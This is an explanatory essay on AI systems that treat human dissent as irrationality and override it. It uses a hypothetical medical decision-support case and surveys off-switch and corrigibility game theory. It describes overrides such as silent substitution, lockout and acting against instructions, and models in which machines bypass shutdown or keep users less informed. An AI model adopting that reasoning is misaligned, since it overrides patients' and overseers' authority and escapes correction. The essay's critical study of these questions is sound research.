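# When AI systems treat human disagreement as irrationality and override it

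## What it means to label disagreement as irrationality

Automated systems recommend medical treatments, check benefit claims, brake cars and answer personal questions, and people often disagree with them. Designers have to decide how a system should respond. One option is to classify the disagreement as a symptom of an error, a bias or an impairment in the person. This raises the questions of whether the classification is correct and, if so, whether it entitles anyone to act against the person's decision.

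*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a medical case that illustrates both questions. A 75-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath and mild chest pain, and a scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. Mortality from untreated lung clots can be as high as 30%, but very small ones may not always need treatment. The usual treatment, a blood thinner, makes bleeding more likely, and this patient has bled from the gut before. A hypothetical decision-support system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinner. The physician, Dr. Parker, would rather withhold the drug and watch the patient closely. The patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and worries about taking them. We can extend the case by supposing that he declines the drug and PE-TER records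 his refusal as impaired judgement.

That record sits in the middle of a three-step inference:

1. The patient disagrees with the recommendation.
2. The system attributes his disagreement to a defect in him.
3. The system, or someone who relies on it, takes the defect as a licence to override him.

Labeling a person's disagreement as irrationality makes a factual claim about that person, which needs evidence beyond the disagreement itself. Overriding their decision also requires authority, which evidence about their mind can't establish alone. Hawkins and Charland (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, point out that courts sometimes separate these questions by having a psychiatrist testify about someone's abilities and a judge decide what practical effect the testimony should have. They add that even after a sound finding of incapacity, when someone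 else, usually a relative, makes the decision, the patient's wishes still count, and forced treatment may fail or damage the patient's trust.

The inference from disagreement to irrationality predates AI. Hawkins and Charland note that doctors in the fairly recent past often assumed patients lacked capacity whenever they refused treatment the doctor thought beneficial. The inference can also be applied to people in general. *SpecEval* (2025), a work on whether AI models adhere to behaviour specifications, includes a sample reply to a user who asks how advanced AI could persuade people to make better decisions. The reply moves directly from human "cognitive limitations that AI wouldn't share" to "increasingly direct intervention". A contrasting reply, marked "Good", has AI supply information and respect human agency. The general version doesn't require a disagreement, because if human cognitive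 limits were enough to justify intervention, they would justify it against every human decision, including good ones.

### Four explanations of a disagreement

The patient may disagree with PE-TER because he has different information. PE-TER compares him with data from similar patients, while he knows what the drug did to him last time. Facts like this, which are relevant to the decision and known to the person but not to the system, are private information. Pozzi and colleagues observe that a patient's account of an illness sometimes fits none of the diagnostic categories a system can process, so the system may lack the information even after the patient has told someone.

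He may also have different values. A man who dreads another bleed more than a modest risk of death has not made a factual mistake. Any system that ranks treatments needs a criterion, and choosing one is a value judgement. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life, without considering its quality. The article calls this "machine paternalism", in which the values of the system's builders displace the patient's.

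Disagreement can also come from plain error on either side. The patient may wrongly believe that the clot has already dissolved, or PE-TER may have misread the scan. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, distinguish these cases with three imaginary breast-cancer patients. For one patient, the physician copies down the treatment history wrongly and the system gets it right. For another, the system misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a woman with no complaints. In the remaining, harder case, the system detects early cancer and the physician does not, but the physician can see how the system might have reached its result. Neither side has necessarily made a mistake in this case, because diagnosis allows a range of defensible answers.

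The four explanations can overlap, and Pozzi and colleagues stress that both sides may be wrong, or each partly right. For example, Dr. Parker might look again at PE-TER's output and settle on a short course of the drug, which neither of them had proposed. Only one of the four explanations is that the person made an error. Labeling the disagreement irrational therefore ignores the other three and interprets the person's error in the least charitable way. It has been formally proved that observed choices alone cannot distinguish between the four.

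Kempt and colleagues worry that such conflicts shift the burden of proof towards the physician who disagrees with the machine. Labelling the disagreement irrational makes this worse. A physician can ordinarily meet a burden of proof by giving reasons, but once the system has classed his judgement as impaired, it treats those reasons as products of the same impaired judgement, and no argument he gives can count in his favour.

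### Being wrong, being irrational and lacking capacity

Error means being wrong about the question at hand. Fully rational people make errors all the time, because good reasoning from incomplete information often leads to false beliefs. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Goldman. A man absorbed in talking with a friend on a subway platform steps onto a downtown train when he wants to go uptown. His mistake doesn't suggest that his mind is impaired, and his friend could correct it with one sentence.

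Irrationality is a fault in how a person's beliefs, aims and choices fit together. Under what Hawkins and Charland call internal rationality, a choice is rational when the relevant beliefs and values are consistent and the person picks the option that best serves their own ends. Someone who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds passes this test, even if others find the choice puzzling. Some theorists want a stricter test. Culver and Gert discuss a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of intense fear, although it helped her before. Her refusal follows from what she currently cares about most, but they call it irrational based on how most reasonable people would judge it, and they consider it grounds for finding her incompetent. The usual reply is that a majority standard gives people with unusual values too little protection. A dialysis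 patient who prefers death to further treatment might fail it because most dialysis patients choose differently.

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and to communicate a choice, judged for one decision at one time. Hawkins and Charland illustrate impaired capacity with a confused elderly woman whose surgeons want to amputate her gangrenous feet. She can repeat what the surgeons told her, but she does not believe it applies to her and talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. A Christian Scientist who hears the same kind of diagnosis and trusts in prayer also disbelieves the doctor, but because of religious doctrine, and clinicians have to distinguish his disbelief from hers.

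A person can meet any one of these three conditions without meeting the others. A man who lacks capacity because of dementia may still be right to refuse a drug that would have harmed him. Ordinary adults reason badly about their futures but still have capacity. Psychologists find that most people are poor at predicting how they will feel in future situations, so a standard that required this ability would disqualify nearly everyone. Clinicians therefore assess capacity by looking at how a patient reaches a decision, and they treat it as settled that a choice against medical advice does not show incapacity.

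Some theorists hold that a patient may need more ability to refuse a treatment than to accept it, when a mistaken refusal would kill him and a mistaken acceptance would do little harm. Critics answer that abilities do not shrink because the stakes rise. Hawkins and Charland give the example of a cook who succeeds with nine omelettes in ten, whether she is making breakfast or taking an entrance test for chef school. The asymmetric view matters for automated systems because it makes dissent a legitimate reason to assess the person more closely, though not enough to conclude that he is impaired.

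### Who dissents

Dr. Parker and her patient can both say no to PE-TER, but their standing to do so differs. She is making a professional judgment about someone else's body, based on her training and what she sees at the bedside, and a colleague can test it. The patient is speaking about his own life, and his claim would hold even if PE-TER were shown to draw on more medical knowledge than he has. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* therefore recommends different powers for each. Clinicians should be able to alter, suspend or reverse the actions that follow from an AI-mediated decision. Patients should be able to question a recommendation, obtain human review and, where feasible, choose a reasonable alternative without AI.

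The patient may refuse the blood thinner, or he may refuse to have PE-TER involved in his care at all. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* divides refusals of the tool into a request to keep AI away from one's data or decisions and a demand that the hospital provide another workflow, which takes staff time and is harder to justify. A record that attributes all of these refusals to impaired judgement omits what the patient refused, which anyone responding to him needs to know.

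### Forms of override

An override, strictly, is any act by which a system's judgement replaces a person's decision. (When people reject a system's output, the word here is "overrule".) In practice the interventions form a scale, and PE-TER could use any of them:

- A warning: the screen shows the death rate for untreated clots before it accepts the refusal.
- Added friction: Dr. Parker must fill in a justification form and wait for a countersignature.
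- Refusal: the system will not draw up a plan for monitoring without the drug.
- Silent substitution: it drops the monitoring option from the list of treatments, or files a different order from the one she entered.
- Lockout: she can no longer change the treatment plan.
- Action against instructions: a connected pump delivers the drug.

A warning leaves the decision with the person making it, so it is at the bottom of the scale and is not yet an override. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, reports that advocates of "nudges" count warnings, reminders and default settings among them, because they change how a choice looks without removing options or adding significant costs. Friction does add a cost. The order of the items in the middle of the list is also debatable. A physician who is locked out knows it and can complain, which she cannot do if her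 options are quietly removed. London and Heidari class filtering a person's information to steer his choice as deception, and on that view silent substitution may be worse than an open lockout.

### Paternalism, automation bias and humility

Many overrides are justified as being for the good of the person overridden. Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because the person interfering believes it will do them good. Paternalism is soft when the person's capacity or information is deficient and hard when neither is. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist will stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage and let him go on if he does. A hard paternalist may keep holding him even if he knows.

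The distinction between hard and soft paternalism explains why the label matters so much. Forcing a blood thinner on a competent, informed man is hard paternalism, which few people defend in medicine. Recording his judgement as impaired makes the same act soft paternalism on paper, even though he is as competent and informed as before.

London and Heidari argue that even a real deficiency is not enough to justify paternalism. They consider it justified only if the person interfering knows what the other person would choose on reflection, the other person is unaware of a fact that would change his choice, there is no way to inform him under the circumstances, and the burdens of interfering do not outweigh the risk averted. The friend who drags the distracted traveller off the wrong train meets all four conditions. On the facts given, PE-TER does not, because someone can tell the patient the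 mortality figures, and his refusal may well rest on values that those figures would not change.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it, or against contrary evidence. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes one way this can happen. Users may assume that a generally successful system has already taken their own reasons into account, and so they drop those reasons. Researchers use "algorithm aversion" for the reverse habit of rejecting an algorithm's advice even though the algorithm outperforms the alternative. The term implies that rejecting the advice is a mistake, so it fits only where someone has shown that the algorithm performs better on the decision in question.

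Epistemic humility means keeping one's confidence, and the actions based on it, within what one's evidence and track record support. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which classifies chatbot replies, counts a reply as humble when it acknowledges uncertainty, encourages the user to test a belief against reality, or recommends a professional. It has a separate category for replies that preserve autonomy by leaving the decision to the user. The separation is useful because a system can be quite sure that a patient is wrong and still leave the choice to him. Humility also does not require a system to give way whenever someone objects.

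### Two opposite failures

A system can err by overriding a sound objection or by deferring to an unsound one. Hawkins and Charland treat the medical versions of both errors as moral failures, because the first takes away a capable person's power to direct his own life and the second fails to protect someone who cannot decide. A false positive is a person whom the system labels as mistaken or impaired but who is neither. A system that applies the label less readily will produce fewer false positives but miss more people who need help, unless it also gets better at telling who is mistaken or impaired.

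Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, give a small example of the deferential failure. A user asks for the capital of the UK, is told "London", and calls this completely false. The model apologises and changes its answer to "Edinburgh". They also explain that counting how often a model keeps or drops its answer is too crude, because a model can maintain, soften, abandon or replace a claim, and can apologise while doing any of these. Challenges also vary, since a user may dispute the truth of a claim, the grounds for it, or the system's right to advise at all. The patient who refuses the blood thinner may accept every fact on PE-TER's screen and dispute only PE-TER's right to make the decision.

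No single kind of evidence covers both steps of the inference. A formal model can show when an override would benefit a person, given assumptions about what the person wants and how he errs, but those assumptions have to be checked separately. Experiments can use questions with known answers, which lets researchers count both failures, but the conditions are artificial. Alnasser and colleagues, for example, describe their conversations as a controlled simulation rather than a sample of real disputes. Field studies have real stakes but rarely show what would have happened if the other side had prevailed. Data from deployed chatbots can show how often a label is applied to users, but seldom whether it was true of them. Case records trace in detail how a label led to harm, but they don't show how often this happens. None of these counts can settle whether a true label would justify an override,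 which is a question for philosophical argument and law.

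## Formal models of when a machine gains by overriding a person

Suppose the pump beside the patient with the lung clot could start the blood thinner without asking anyone. Whether he gains from this depends on how likely the drug is to help him and on how often he refuses things that would have helped. AI safety researchers have studied this trade-off in small mathematical games, in which a machine and a person both pursue the person's good but know different things. The games assume that the machine has no interests of its own, and they don't include any right of the person to decide. Both simplifications strengthen the case for overriding, yet even in these games it helps the person only under certain conditions.

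### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a machine that is considering a single action. The action is worth some amount U to a person, and U may be negative. The person knows U. The machine has only a probability distribution over it, because people can't write down everything they want. The machine moves first and can do one of three things:

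- act at once, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- announce the action and wait, after which the person either allows it (yielding U) or presses the off switch (yielding 0).

Acting at once is the override in this game, since it takes away the person's chance to refuse.

A rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Its expected value is E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for an average weighted by probability. A machine that doesn't wait has to pick one option for all the cases at once, so the best it can get is max(E[U], 0). In every single case, the larger of U and 0 is at least U and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least the average of U, and at least 0:

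E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U. This is an instance of the general result in decision theory that free information never has negative value for someone who can use it. Even a machine that is nearly certain the action is good loses nothing by waiting, though it gains little.

The proof assumes that the person knows what the action is worth to her and chooses accordingly. Outside the model, people meet both conditions only in part. For example, the patient with the clot knows how he felt on blood thinners last time, but not whether the clot will grow.

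Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a machine that treats the person's response as a chance event unrelated to U, like a lightning strike that cuts its power. Waiting then yields some fraction of E[U], which is never better than the best the machine could do alone. Recording a refusal as impaired judgement can have the same effect. If the refusal is only a symptom, it carries no information about whether the drug is good for the patient, and the machine has nothing to gain by asking him.

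### People who sometimes choose wrongly

Most people fall between the perfectly rational person and the lightning strike. The game represents them with noisy rationality, a model in which people usually choose the better option and err more often when the options are close in value. The probability that the person allows the action is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how noisy her choices are. At β = 0 she is perfectly rational. As β grows she approaches a coin toss, and the advantage of waiting shrinks until it disappears.

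The paper illustrates the case for overriding a person with a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong with the driving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, since it rests on a limited capacity to reason.

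For a machine whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive an exact formula. Compared with the better of acting and switching off, the gain from waiting is

σ² × (the person's responsiveness) − |μ| × (the probability of a correction)

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value to her, U, rises. A correction occurs when she reverses what the machine would have done alone. The subtracted term is the expected loss from her corrections if they were made at random, and the other term is the value of the information in them. Only the loss remains if her choices don't respond to U, or if σ² is zero, however responsive she is. A machine that is certain of U therefore has a reason to bypass anyone who is less than perfectly rational.

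Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether designers should simply make machines very uncertain, using a version of the game where the machine receives a noisy signal of each customer's preferences. The machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. An overconfident machine is hard to correct. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but made the machine less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

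### How much human error makes an override pay

An example with invented numbers shows how the machine's confidence and the person's error rate interact. Suppose giving the drug is worth +4 to the patient with probability 0.75 and −6 with probability 0.25, and the patient misjudges the drug at the same rate, e, whether it would help or harm him. This is simpler than noisy rationality because his error rate doesn't depend on the stakes.

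Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. If the machine waits, the patient accepts a helpful drug with probability 1 − e and a harmful one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.75 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.25 × 6 × e = 3 − 4.5e

If the patient never errs, waiting is worth 3 and acting is worth 1.5. The two are equal when the patient's error rate, e, is 1/3, and above that rate the machine does better by overriding the patient.

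If the machine instead assigns the good outcome a probability of 0.95 and nothing else changes, acting is worth 3.5, waiting is worth 3.8 − 4.1e, and the threshold falls to about 7%. The table lists the threshold for several levels of confidence.

| Machine's probability that the drug helps | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the patient never errs | Error rate above which acting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
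| 0.60 | 0 | 2.40 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 3.00 | 3.60 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 3.90 | 3.96 | 1.5% |

The patient is the same man in every row, so greater confidence alone lowers the amount of human error needed to justify an override. At a confidence of 0.99, an ordinary level of human error is more than enough. The game includes no check on whether the confidence is deserved.

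The machine can also be wrong about the person. Suppose that its estimate of 0.75 is correct and that the patient errs 10% of the time, but the machine believes he errs 40% of the time. It calculates that waiting is worth 1.2 and acting is worth 1.5, so it acts. Waiting would in fact have been worth 2.55, so the false belief leaves the patient 1.05 worse off, a loss of about two fifths.

He loses as much if the machine is right about how often he errs but wrong about the drug. Suppose it correctly estimates that he errs 10% of the time but puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.95 when it is really 0.75. Because 10% is above the 7% threshold, it overrides him. It expects this to gain 0.11 (3.5 rather than 3.39), but the override loses 1.05 on average. A machine can therefore accurately estimate how often someone errs and still wrongly override them if it overrates its own judgement.

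Deferring can also be a mistake. If the patient errs 40% of the time but the machine believes he errs only 10% of the time, it waits and gets 1.2 instead of the 1.5 it would get by acting. That loss is small, but it grows with the patient's impairment. If he is so confused that he chooses wrongly 90% of the time, waiting is worth −1.05, and a machine that defers leaves him 2.55 worse off than one that acts.

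All of these comparisons assume that the machine has not yet asked the person. Once a patient has refused a drug, his refusal is itself evidence about the drug, which changes the calculation. The game also takes e as given, but e is hard to estimate from someone's behaviour, and the measured error rates of people who overrule algorithms vary with the setting.

### Wrongful refusals and wrongful permissions

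A single error rate hides a distinction that matters a great deal here. A person can refuse an action that would have helped or permit one that will do harm. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, treat the two separately. They argue that the machine's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when it is good, its average value when it is bad, and the person's reliability in each of those cases. (The theorem as printed has a slip in one term, which the proof gets right.)

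By their formula, acting at once is better than waiting when the expected value lost to wrongful refusals exceeds the expected harm prevented by rightful ones. In the original example, with the good outcome at 0.75, a patient whose only mistake is to refuse helpful drugs must do so more than half the time before acting at once is better. If his only mistake is to accept harmful drugs, waiting is never worse than acting, however gullible he is. Evidence that someone is easily misled is therefore no reason for a machine to bypass his veto. The machine would need evidence that he refuses things that are good for him.

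To reach this result, Wängberg and colleagues model the fallible person as a fully rational player with uncertain aims. A move by "Nature" determines whether she tries to get the best outcome or the worst one. This lets them use standard game theory and drop the assumption that beliefs are normally distributed. The method works because the person has only two options, so a wrong choice is always the worst one. With a third option, such as the short course of the drug that Dr. Parker might settle on, she could choose wrongly without choosing the worst.

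The five numbers are also enough only if a person's reliability is unrelated to how much is at stake. A noisily rational person makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, so a plain count of her mistakes understates how well she decides. People may also panic over the decisions that matter most, in which case the count would overstate how well they decide.

The rule that more human error favours more overriding can fail when several machines are involved. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, study two machines that can each act or ask a person for supervision. In some of their games, the machines are unsure whether each has a single best move or whether, as in rock-paper-scissors, its best move depends on what the other does. In these games, a machine can ask for supervision more often as the person becomes less rational.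 The result assumes that the person follows a fixed strategy whatever the machines do, which is plausible for a busy supervisor but not for an attentive one.

### Learning what someone wants from her orders

The off-switch game contains one decision, but people usually give a machine many instructions, and the machine could use earlier ones to interpret the latest. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this situation. At each step a person orders one of several actions, and a robot either carries out the order or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights, and the robot infers them from her orders.

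Milli and colleagues compare this robot with one that always obeys, and call its expected extra reward the autonomy advantage. They prove that a robot acting on the average of its beliefs about the weights never does worse than the obedient robot, provided its model is correct. The two do equally well at every step only if the person is perfectly rational. Any single order may be a mistake, but the mistakes cancel out over many orders, so in the long run the robot learns the weights and obeys only orders that really are best. If the person is more erratic, the eventual advantage is larger, but the robot takes longer to learn from her.

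This gives a reason to override people sometimes, since an assistant that carries out every mistaken order leaves its owner worse off. It also differs from treating disagreement as a sign of irrationality. The robot still uses the person's own choices as the standard, and departs from an order because her other orders suggest that she wants something else.

The theorem depends on the robot having the right model of the person's preferences, and Milli and colleagues think it almost certain that a real robot's model will be wrong. They simulated the consequences with ten actions to choose from at each step. When the robot's model included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the true model, and it still did better than a blindly obedient robot. When the model left out features that the person cared about, the robot was less obedient than it should have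 been. Its autonomy advantage could then turn negative, meaning the person would have been better off with the blindly obedient robot.

A medical system that tracks survival but not a patient's dread of a second bleed can't represent his reason for refusing, so it will treat his refusal as random error.

In extreme cases, no weights in the robot's model could explain a person's order. Milli and colleagues give an example of three actions with two features each, valued at (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The last action is best if the two features' weights add up to a positive number, and the first is best if they add up to a negative one. The middle action is never the single best, so the robot won't carry out an order for it, however often the person repeats it. A patient who asks for half a dose could face the same problem if the system scores every option on a straight line from no treatment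 to full treatment.

A robot can use a person's orders to detect a fault in its own model. It first obeys every order for an initial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations. For each order, it fits its model to that order alone and checks whether the fitted model recommends the same action. A good model should nearly always pass. If the model fails too often, the robot treats it as incomplete and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when the model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

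This check counts unexplained dissent as evidence against the machine's model of the person. But when the choice is yes or no and the options differ in some feature that the model tracks, some set of weights can explain either answer, so the check would never flag a problem. Accepting or refusing a drug is such a choice.

Milli and colleagues also examine a robot that misjudges how noisy the person is. If it estimates the weights from her orders alone, the error does not change its actions, because a different noise level rescales all the weights by the same factor. If it also uses prior beliefs about what people want, the error can change its actions, because the noisier it assumes she is, the more those beliefs outweigh her orders. Overestimating people's irrationality therefore does the most damage in machines that start with strong prior beliefs.

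### When the error is in the machine

The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a machine maximises a reward that only the person knows. The off-switch result depends on the machine being uncertain about what the person wants, and the possibilities it considers must include the person's true preferences. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs scenarios in which a programmer has made an error in the set of reward functions that the machine considers possible, and the error removes the machine's incentive to follow a shutdown command.

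Suppose that a programmer leaves the −6 outcome out of the drug example. The machine is then certain that the drug helps. By the machine's calculation, letting the patient decide can only make things worse, so any chance that he would wrongly refuse is enough to justify bypassing him. If he does get to refuse, the machine can explain the refusal only as a mistake, because its model contains no state of the world in which he would be right.

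Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, accept that this is a real problem but point out that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. That is true, but with most software errors, a person who notices the problem can still turn the machine off. In Carey's scenarios, a single error both gives the machine the wrong goal and removes its reason to stop when told. The argument for deference is weakest when the machine has the wrong goal, which is when people most need an off switch.

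### Facts that the machine has and the person lacks

The machine may also have relevant information that the person lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the person sees everything. They prove that a machine can then do best by acting without permission, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

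Their main example is about deleting files. A user's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. An assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant can tell which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields 0:

| User's system | Code made for 1.0 | Code made for 2.0 |
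|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code she is approving. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and to approve on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is then 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the user keeps the same policy, but the pair now get the +3 from running the older code on version 1.0. The expected payoff rises to 7/4, which is higher than under any other arrangement.

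Everyone in this game is rational, so a machine can gain by overriding a person who has no bias or impairment. The user's refusals on version 1.0 are sound given what she knows, but they still leave her worse off. A system would be wrong to infer bias or impairment from the success of its overrides.

Garber and colleagues also find that the machine can always defer to the person without loss if everything it observes is redundant given what she observes, or if it can tell her everything it has seen before she decides. In the file example, one sentence about the code would make the override unnecessary. London and Heidari reached a similar conclusion by philosophical argument, holding that paternalism is justified only if there is no way to inform the person.

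Partial remedies are less dependable. Garber and colleagues give examples showing that telling the person more about her own situation, or widening a channel for messages that remains limited, can make the machine defer less often in optimal play. In a three-version variant of the file game, the assistant always asks a user who sees only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the full number, it stops asking about one type of code. The pair do better overall because her more precise knowledge lets them divide the work in a new way.

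If a user doesn't consider what the machine's request implies about the facts, giving her more information can lower the payoff. A machine that serves her interests could therefore have an incentive to keep her less informed.

The assumption that machines and people hold different information is realistic, but the result depends mainly on assuming that both maximise the same payoff and know the rules of the game. Garber and colleagues concede that the payoff in such a model may not capture everything a person cares about, in which case it would be worrying if the machine avoided her veto to maximise it. They also leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

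### The cost of asking

All the results that favour waiting assume that asking the person carries no penalty. In the drug example, a penalty of 0.5 per question lowers the error threshold from 33% to 22%. Once the penalty exceeds 1.5, the machine does better by bypassing even a patient who never errs. In practice, asking always has some drawback, if only the time it takes, so this assumption almost never holds, although the drawback is often small compared with the stakes.

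The person may also not look closely when asked. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), she can either trust the machine or oversee it, and the original off-switch game is the special case in which she always oversees. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds separate penalties for the machine's question and for the person's effort in checking. If she approves an action without checking it, asking her incurs a penalty and brings no benefit. Strong automation bias therefore weakens the case for asking her. When asking carries no penalty, however, the machine gains no advantage by acting alone, even if she approves harmful actions.

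Someone has to choose a value for this cost, and a high value allows the machine to override a person without assuming anything about how that person thinks. A hospital that reviewed only the error rates it had assumed for its patients would miss the effect of setting the cost high.

### Options that a person cannot rank

In the models so far, each option has a single value to the person, even if she sometimes misjudges it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) allows for people who can't rank their options. In its model, the person first sends the machine a record of her choices, such as which of two risottos with different amounts of butter she prefers. The machine estimates her tastes from the record, then makes a new recipe, keeps to the old one, or lets her decide.

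In each of 1,000 simulations, a machine learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy choices. A machine that kept only its single best estimate of her tastes never let her decide. Three methods that also tracked uncertainty did defer to her, with little difference between them. The single-estimate machine can override her without rating her judgment as poor, because it doesn't represent its own uncertainty and so never calculates a benefit from asking her.

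A person may be unable to rank two options because they are too close for her to tell apart. Benavoli and colleagues let her choose both, but subtract a penalty for the imprecision, so a machine that is certain of her tastes never does best by consulting her about options she can't distinguish. If the machine is uncertain, the answer depends on a rule that the designer picks. A strict rule favours deferring only if the worst result of her indecision is at least as good as the alternatives, while a lenient rule uses the best result instead. These conclusions depend on the penalty and the rule, which both reflect a judgment that data can't supply about how much a person's hesitation should count against her.

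A person may also have aims that she can't trade off against each other. The patient with the clot, for example, wants to live and wants never to bleed like that again, and he may be unable to weigh one against the other. The model then treats one course as better than another only if it is at least as good for both aims and better for one. If he is rational and the machine is uncertain about his aims, no course is better than deferring to him. But there may also be no course better than acting, and then the model doesn't determine which the machine should do. Benavoli and colleagues expect machines to defer more in such cases, because several aims are harder to estimate than one, but they don't prove it.

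Their model also assumes that both sides know the machine's starting beliefs, which they say is unlikely in real applications. Incomparable options, by contrast, are common in everyday life, and a machine that scores them all on a single scale will sometimes treat a person's hesitation as noise.

### Deference that does not depend on the machine's estimate

In all of these games, the machine defers because the person is a useful source of information about what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine with another source of the same information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of such a source as a condition for deference, along with calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person. As machines learn more about people from other sources, they have less reason to ask the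 person.

Some researchers therefore want a machine's deference to depend on something other than its opinion of the person. Carey recommends looking for systems that follow shutdown commands even if their beliefs about human values are wrong, under weaker assumptions such as that one small, verified module works correctly. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks deference strictly above success at the task, so that no expected benefit can outweigh it, and proves that this works in a single round of the partially observable game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends the signalling approach by including a shutdown command in the person's message, separate from her preferences among actions.

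A machine built to defer in this way stops when a person presses the switch, without first assessing whether she is rational, so mistakenly labeling her irrational can't cancel her veto. It would also stop for the toddler in the car. Designers who choose this design must therefore decide in advance who gets a switch and for which decisions.

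## Why behaviour alone cannot show that a person is irrational

Outside the off-switch game, a machine has to estimate how often a person errs, and the obvious evidence is what the person does. PE-TER might have a record of every treatment that the patient with the lung clot ever accepted or refused. But to judge how well he chooses, PE-TER would have to know what he wants, which it can infer from his choices only by already assuming how well he chooses.

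Inverse reinforcement learning is the computer science term for inferring what people want from their behaviour. A program takes a record of someone's actions and searches for a reward function, a numerical description of what the person wants, that explains those actions. The program needs a behavioural model, which is a rule for how wants turn into actions. The strictest rule is that people always choose what is best for them, and a common looser one, noisy rationality, is that they usually do. Every model in use is at least partly wrong, because no one has a full account of how human wants become actions. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such an account would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science.

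A program can predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program that infers his preferences from his behaviour alone could wrongly conclude that he prefers smoking, and still predict accurately that he will smoke.

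### Three explanations of one refusal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. The paper describes a person as a reward function combined with a planner, the process that turns wants into actions, including every bias and slip. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Any reward function is compatible with that behaviour, because there is always a possible planner that ignores the reward function and produces the same behaviour regardless.

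At least three pairs fit the patient's refusals:

- **A rational planner with one reward function.** He wants to avoid the drug, and refusing gets him what he wants.
- **An anti-rational planner with the opposite reward function.** He wants the drug, and he reliably picks whatever serves his wants worst.
- **An indifferent planner with an empty reward function.** Refusing is simply what he does, and no outcome is better or worse for him.

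All three pairs predict the same refusals. If the patient is rational, PE-TER should respect his refusal. If he is anti-rational, PE-TER should reverse it, and if he is indifferent, what PE-TER does makes no difference to him.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine has complete information about what the person would do in every situation, so observing him for longer can't help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar limit for personal archives. If two possible people would leave identical records but want different things, any procedure that uses only the records will be wrong about at least one of them half the time or more.

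Two opposite reward functions can fit the same behaviour even if the person is rational under both. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confidence that his hand is better. These goals are opposites in this hand, but calling is rational in both cases because her belief about who will win differs too.

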